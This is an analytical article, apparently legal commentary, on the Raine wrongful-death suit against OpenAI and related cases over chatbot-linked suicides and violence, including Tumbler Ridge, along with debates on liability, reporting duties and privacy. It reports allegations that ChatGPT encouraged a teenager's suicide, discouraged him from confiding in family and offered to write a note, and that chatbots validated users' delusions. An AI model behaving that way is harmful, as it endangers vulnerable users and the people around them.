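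OpenAI also said that Adam had found detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including on a website and another AI service. This matters more for causation, because if he already had all the information he needed, ChatGPT's may have made no difference. The Raines could still rely on their allegations that ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, which other sources of information wouldn't explain.

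OpenAI counts more than 100 times that ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help, Bloomberg Law reported. That is evidence against the idea that ChatGPT only encouraged him, but the total doesn't show when the referrals were made. A hundred referrals in the winter would do little to excuse what ChatGPT wrote in April, and a single reply can contain both a hotline number and harmful help.

OpenAI's argument from its terms of use is weaker. The terms forbid anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and forbid all users from seeking help with self-harm or bypassing safeguards. OpenAI said that Adam bypassed the safeguards. But a maker has to plan for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI could easily have foreseen that teenagers would use a popular homework tool without asking their parents, especially when it did not verify ages. California also generally lets minors cancel their contracts,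 so the terms may not bind Adam.

OpenAI also blamed the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". It said Adam had told ChatGPT that people he trusted ignored his cries for help. Even if a jury accepted this, OpenAI might still owe part of the damages, because California juries can divide fault. If jurors valued the parents' loss of Adam's companionship at $10 million and assigned 30% of the fault to others, OpenAI might owe $7 million.

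Edelson called OpenAI's filing "disturbing". He told the press that the company was blaming everyone else, even Adam, for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". He also said OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life, when, by his account, ChatGPT gave Adam a pep talk and offered to write a suicide note. His own firm's complaint dates such an offer to five days before the death. The difference may not matter much to liability, but it's a reason to check the logs before relying on either side's summary.

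The full logs should show when the referrals came, what ChatGPT wrote after them, how often Adam got past a warning, and whether he or the chatbot first raised particular subjects. They could also show anything he mentioned having learned elsewhere. They can't show what he would have done without ChatGPT, or whether his relatives really ignored him, because they contain only his account. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. In a December 2025 update, the company said the family had chosen to keep only a selected portion sealed and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on the rest.

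### The request for memorial-service records

In September 2025, OpenAI asked the Raines for footage of Adam's memorial services, a list of those who attended and a list of everyone who had supervised him in the previous five years. Edelson called the requests "despicable" and accused OpenAI of going after grieving parents.

The lists have a plausible legal purpose. Teachers, coaches, friends and relatives might know about Adam's mental health before he used ChatGPT, other pressures on him, or missed cries for help. They could also describe his relationship with his parents, whose wrongful death claim includes the loss of his companionship. Defendants in similar cases want the same sort of evidence. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that in September 2026, social media companies and teenage plaintiffs in California argued over whether jurors should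 hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes.

The request for footage is much harder to justify. A eulogy might mention something relevant about Adam's life, but California doesn't compensate parents for grief itself in a wrongful death case, so pictures of people mourning would be of little use in assessing damages. OpenAI could have started with the list of supervisors and interviewed them. California judges can limit requests that intrude too far on privacy, and this one seems a good candidate for such a limit. OpenAI's December update says it seeks only relevant information.

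### Do the First Amendment or Section 230 protect OpenAI?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This is why someone defamed in a Facebook post usually has to sue the post's author rather than Facebook. NBC News reported that OpenAI raised Section 230 as a defense in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit.

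ChatGPT wrote the replies, which makes it harder for OpenAI to claim immunity under Section 230. OpenAI could argue that a model only recombines other people's text, much as a search engine summarizes websites. The law-firm commentary *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* anticipates that argument but notes that courts built the immunity around publication, not design. The statute also does not protect anyone who helped create or develop the content, even in part. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text might fall outside the statute's protection. Immunity is probably one of OpenAI's weaker defences, although courts have not settled whether it applies to chatbots.

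The First Amendment is a more serious threat to Edelson. The day after the Raines sued, legal experts told the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, that the case could depend on it. Press reports of OpenAI's answer mention Section 230 but no First Amendment defence. Character Technologies raised one in *Garcia*, arguing that users have a right to receive its chatbot's output. It compared the chatbot to songs, films and video games, over which courts had dismissed earlier suits. Conway let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output was protected speech. She left the company free to argue the point again.

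OpenAI could cite *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which a California appeals court relied partly on the First Amendment to reject a suit by parents who blamed Ozzy Osbourne's music for their son's suicide. But Osbourne recorded his music for the general public, while GPT-4o was replying to what one boy had just told it and, according to the Raines, gave him practical help with suicide. A court could find that difference decisive without deciding whether chatbot output in general is speech.

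Edelson tries to avoid the problem by suing over features such as memory and missing safeguards, as Garcia did, which also helps him on the product question. But his strongest evidence on causation is what ChatGPT wrote, and the more he relies on particular sentences, the more easily OpenAI can argue that he is suing over speech. He needs Conway's answer, that the design made possible the words that did the harm.

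In a separate Florida case, a woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It made a related argument in *Raine*, calling Adam's use "unforeseeable". That will be hard to maintain if OpenAI's own records match the flags that Edelson's firm counted.

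## Edelson's other cases, the dispute over coordination and his appeals to lawmakers

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court put *Raine* and eleven other suits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding, over the Raines' objection. Lawyers for other plaintiffs had requested the coordination, and OpenAI supported it. One of the groups that requested it was the Tech Justice Law Project, which had helped Edelson bring *Raine* five months earlier.

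### The fight over coordination

The judge in a coordinated proceeding handles the motions and evidence-gathering that the suits share. Each family keeps its own suit, and the judge can still hold separate trials.

The Tech Justice Law Project, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Lanier Law Firm asked for the cases to be coordinated on 14 November 2025, eight days after filing the first of their own suits. Their memorandum, which accompanies the Superior Court of California's order, covers seven of those suits and *Raine*. They argue that all eight concern GPT-4o, the same defendants and the same features. The lawyers expected to question at least 20 company personnel, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and wanted to do so only once. They also worried that different judges would rule inconsistently on new legal questions, including those raised by OpenAI's likely First Amendment arguments.

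They made a shaky argument to the court that the timing was ideal because discovery had not begun in any of the eight cases. OpenAI had asked the Raines for the memorial-service records in September, and it answered their complaint eleven days after the memorandum.

Edelson's clients in two cases, the Raines and First County Bank, opposed the petition. The Daily Journal's report, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), mentions objections from only one plaintiffs' lawyer. The order doesn't give their reasons, but they were probably worried about delay and control. *Raine* was the oldest case, and coordination meant waiting for newer ones. It also let the judge appoint lead lawyers to make decisions for every plaintiff, whereas Edelson's firm had been running *Raine* alone.

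The order doesn't explain why OpenAI supported coordination either. A defendant has obvious reasons to prefer one judge and one round of depositions, and OpenAI had already filed its own motion for a stay. Murphy's order made that motion unnecessary by pausing all twelve cases until a new judge took over. During the pause, he barred discovery motions and challenges to the pleadings, but still required the two sides to negotiate over discovery answers already in dispute.

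Judge Ethan Schulman, who now runs the proceeding, approved a leadership team in August 2026 that the plaintiffs' lawyers had jointly proposed. It has four co-lead counsel, one liaison and a six-member steering committee. He warned them to work "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they didn't cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). One co-lead is Rachel Lanier, who recently co-led the trial team that won a $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube. Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* doesn't name the others, so it's unclear whether Edelson's firm is on the team.

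Lanier's firm counted 19 suits in the proceeding. By 1 December 2026 there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In the case it describes, a father alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his 15-year-old son's suicidal thinking in March and April 2026. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, so the suit probably concerns a later model. The petitioners argued that every case involves the same version, which no longer seems true.

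Reports up to early December 2026 describe no ruling on a challenge to the pleadings and no trial date for *Raine*.

### Four extensions of the Raine theory

Since December 2025, Edelson has applied the theory behind *Raine* to other kinds of victims and to another company.

**Adams.** In December 2025, First County Bank sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco Superior Court as executor for Suzanne Adams, who was 83. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, that August. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions over months and validated his belief that she was a threat to him, according to a summary by Edelson PC (2026).

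The chats at issue weren't Adams's, so OpenAI can't accuse her of misusing ChatGPT, as it accuses Adam Raine of doing. California has also let bystanders sue over defective products since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). But OpenAI can argue against the bank that a deliberate killing by someone else broke the chain of causation.

Soelberg's estate, represented by another firm, sued OpenAI separately in federal court, and OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause that suit because of the Adams case. He refused on 13 April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Courthouse News reported that he accused the company of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law". The ruling was procedural and didn't address liability. Seeborg also wrote that whether ChatGPT encourages harm to others is not necessarily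 the same question as whether it encourages self-harm. That distinction could cause trouble for Edelson, because proof that GPT-4o was unsafe for suicidal users wouldn't automatically help the Adams estate.

In March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued over Google's chatbot, Gemini, in federal court in Northern California. His son Jonathan, 36, had died by suicide in Florida the previous October. Edelson's firm alleges that Gemini drew Jonathan into an immersive delusional world, and that this led him to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami International Airport.

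Much of the evidence in *Raine* does not apply to the Gemini case. OpenAI's Model Spec and Altman's launch decisions do not concern Gemini, and parental controls would not have protected a 36-year-old. Edelson has to prove that Gemini has its own defect. If he can, that would suggest the danger comes from how companies generally build chatbots, and not only from one rushed OpenAI model.

**Jane Doe.** In April 2026, a woman suing under a pseudonym accused OpenAI of helping her former partner stalk her. Her complaint alleges that he used ChatGPT to fabricate psychological reports and write threatening messages. On its AI page, Edelson PC says that OpenAI's software flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated his account, but that a human reviewer restored it. She then reported him by name, and she says OpenAI promised "appropriate action" but never followed up. He later faced four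 felony charges, and a court found him incompetent to stand trial.

In *Raine*, the family says OpenAI's software detected the danger and nobody acted. In this case, a person allegedly took the wrong action, and the victim herself had warned the company. If she can prove that, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it couldn't have known.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then six people at a school, and then herself. Edelson's firm filed seven suits against OpenAI and Altman on 29 April, in the same federal court as Gavalas. The claims include negligence, product liability, and aiding and abetting. Students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed thirty more suits on 2 September.

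OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's account eight months earlier, in June 2025, for what one complaint calls "gun violence activity and planning". The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that their superiors overruled them. OpenAI deactivated the account but didn't contact the police. The shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. Altman has publicly apologized for not alerting the police.

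The September suits add an allegation about who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes a complaint that attributes it, on information and belief, to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, "or someone in his chain of command". Edelson told the press, without that qualification, that Lehane, who is not a defendant, was focused on the political and public relations fallout. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision and said that the investigators report to Kwon.

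OpenAI also wants the cases out of California. In a motion to dismiss, it argues that the victims, police, mental-health providers and school officials are in British Columbia, where a California court can't compel them to testify, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The argument is serious because the plaintiffs must show that a call to the police would have changed something. But the people who decided not to call worked for OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco. The choice of country would also affect damages, since Canadian courts cap awards for pain and suffering and tend to grant much less in punitive damages.

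### Should OpenAI have called the police?

The Tumbler Ridge facts are better established than most of those in *Raine*, because OpenAI agrees that it shut down the account without reporting it. But its legal duty is less certain, because American law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers from somebody else's violence. One exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. OpenAI is not a therapist, so a court would have to extend that reasoning a long way to apply it here.

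Edelson could also argue that OpenAI helped create the danger. "This is technology where the chatbot is helping plan murders," he said in remarks reported by Claims Journal (2026), contrasting this with someone asking Google where to buy a gun. If ChatGPT took part in the planning, OpenAI couldn't easily call itself a bystander. Whether it did depends on what it wrote to the shooter, which the flag alone doesn't show.

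If Edelson wins, companies will have a reason to read more private conversations and report more of them. Techdirt, a technology policy site, argues that liability consistently produces "more surveillance, more snitching, and less privacy for everyone". It cites OpenAI's announcement that a small team would review the chats of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. By the plaintiffs' account, though, OpenAI's staff were already reviewing such chats in June 2025, before the Raines sued, so lawsuits may have expanded the practice but didn't start it.

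The better objection is that if courts punish companies only for the attackers they fail to report, over-reporting becomes the safe choice. Suppose OpenAI's reviewers saw 10,000 accounts a year that discussed attacks, and ten of those users would go on to commit one. Reporting them all would send the police after 9,990 people who were never going to hurt anyone, including novelists and teenagers showing off. People might then stop telling a chatbot about frightening thoughts, including some whom it could have directed to help. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that experts urged caution for similar reasons when Canada's government threatened a new law.

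Edelson has made a version of the privacy argument himself. In 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve users' chats, including deleted ones. Edelson called the order "insane" and warned of mass surveillance, according to Morning Answer Chicago's *Jay Edelson Sounds Alarm Over ChatGPT Privacy Ruling*. He objected that lawyers might read strangers' conversations about their mental health and relationships.

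Edelson's positions are compatible, though there is some tension between them. The preservation order covered millions of people with no connection to the copyright dispute, while the Tumbler Ridge suits concern one account that, the plaintiffs say, trained staff had already reviewed and judged dangerous. But OpenAI could find that account only because its software checks everyone's messages.

Edelson PC, which represents families in Tumbler Ridge, comes closest to answering the objection in a piece about that case. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* asks whether OpenAI's policies accounted for "the risk of not reporting, or only the risk of over-reporting". That's a fair question, and it suggests a limited duty to report when trained reviewers conclude that a threat to real people is credible. Such a rule would require no extra scanning, but it could backfire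 if companies responded by hiring fewer reviewers or discouraging them from writing down what they think.

OpenAI's stated standard is stricter, requiring an "imminent and credible" risk to others before it notifies the police. The attack came eight months after the flag, so the company could plausibly say the danger hadn't looked imminent. But a report at the time of the flag would have given the police eight months to investigate.

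OpenAI also faces pressure to keep chats private. Two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that it misled them about privacy while "strangers" at outside companies reviewed millions of chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI could reduce the conflict between privacy and safety by telling users plainly who may read their chats and what would lead it to contact the police.

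### Lawmakers, judges and the press

Matthew Raine testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September 2025, three weeks after the family sued. He told senators that ChatGPT had gone from a homework helper to a confidant and then a "suicide coach". Edelson's firm says it represented the family in the testimony. The hearing gave the family's allegations a national audience two months before OpenAI answered them in court. The testimony added little evidence because OpenAI's lawyers could not cross-examine him.

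Edelson's firm also says it has advised California Governor Gavin Newsom's office, state Attorney General Rob Bonta, and state and federal lawmakers on AI safety legislation. In its account, the firm names no bill or ballot measure and doesn't describe the advice, so outsiders can't judge how much influence it had. Edelson has been more specific about privacy, calling for congressional hearings and clearer consumer protections in the interview about the preservation order.

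The firm also says it has worked with "hundreds of federal judges" on AI literacy and judicial training. Federal judges are hearing the Gavalas and Tumbler Ridge cases. Judges do need to understand the technology, but a firm with so many suits pending is not a neutral teacher, and OpenAI might reasonably ask which judges attended and what the firm taught them.

Edelson tends to give interviews when he files. In September 2026 he spoke to NPR and to The Guardian (2026) about the new Tumbler Ridge suits, and his firm reposted the Guardian's story and one by The New York Times (2026) on its website. The firm boasts that its cases "don't chase the news — they break it" on a page where it also tells readers they may have a claim and offers a free case review. Press coverage can therefore bring in clients as well as put pressure on defendants. The page wrongly places all eight Tumbler Ridge killings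 at the school, although two happened at the shooter's home.

According to the same page, the firm takes these cases on "a full contingency basis". The firm doesn't publish its percentage. If its share were one third, which is common in American injury cases, it would receive $3 million from a $9 million recovery. With 37 Tumbler Ridge suits alone, Edelson has a large financial interest in persuading the public, judges and lawmakers that AI companies should pay for such harms. That is no reason to dismiss his arguments. Without contingency fees, families who couldn't pay by the hour would struggle to sue a company of OpenAI's size. But he could earn a great deal from a settlement that didn't change ChatGPT.

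### Regulation by lawsuit

Critics of regulation by lawsuit can make a good case. A jury looks at one death in hindsight, without hearing from the people a chatbot helped or those whose chats a company would read because of the verdict. Courts may also give companies incompatible instructions. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October 2026. With Florida's suit from June, nine state courts could consider many of the same claims at the same time, in addition to the private cases in San Francisco. A settlement can also end a case before any court sets a rule, as when Megan Garcia settled with Character Technologies.

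The main argument for the lawsuits is that there are few alternatives. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond at NPR that only people who profit from the technology examine AI companies' safety systems. He wants the law to require companies to report violent threats, which would be clearer than waiting for a jury to decide. But a new law wouldn't compensate the families in Tumbler Ridge, and legislators can still replace any rule the courts create.

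Lawsuits are also good at settling disputes of fact. Edelson and Kwon disagree about who decided not to call the police in June 2025, and emails and sworn testimony could show which of them is right. But legislators are better placed to decide how many private conversations a company should read and report, because almost none of the people affected will be in the courtroom.
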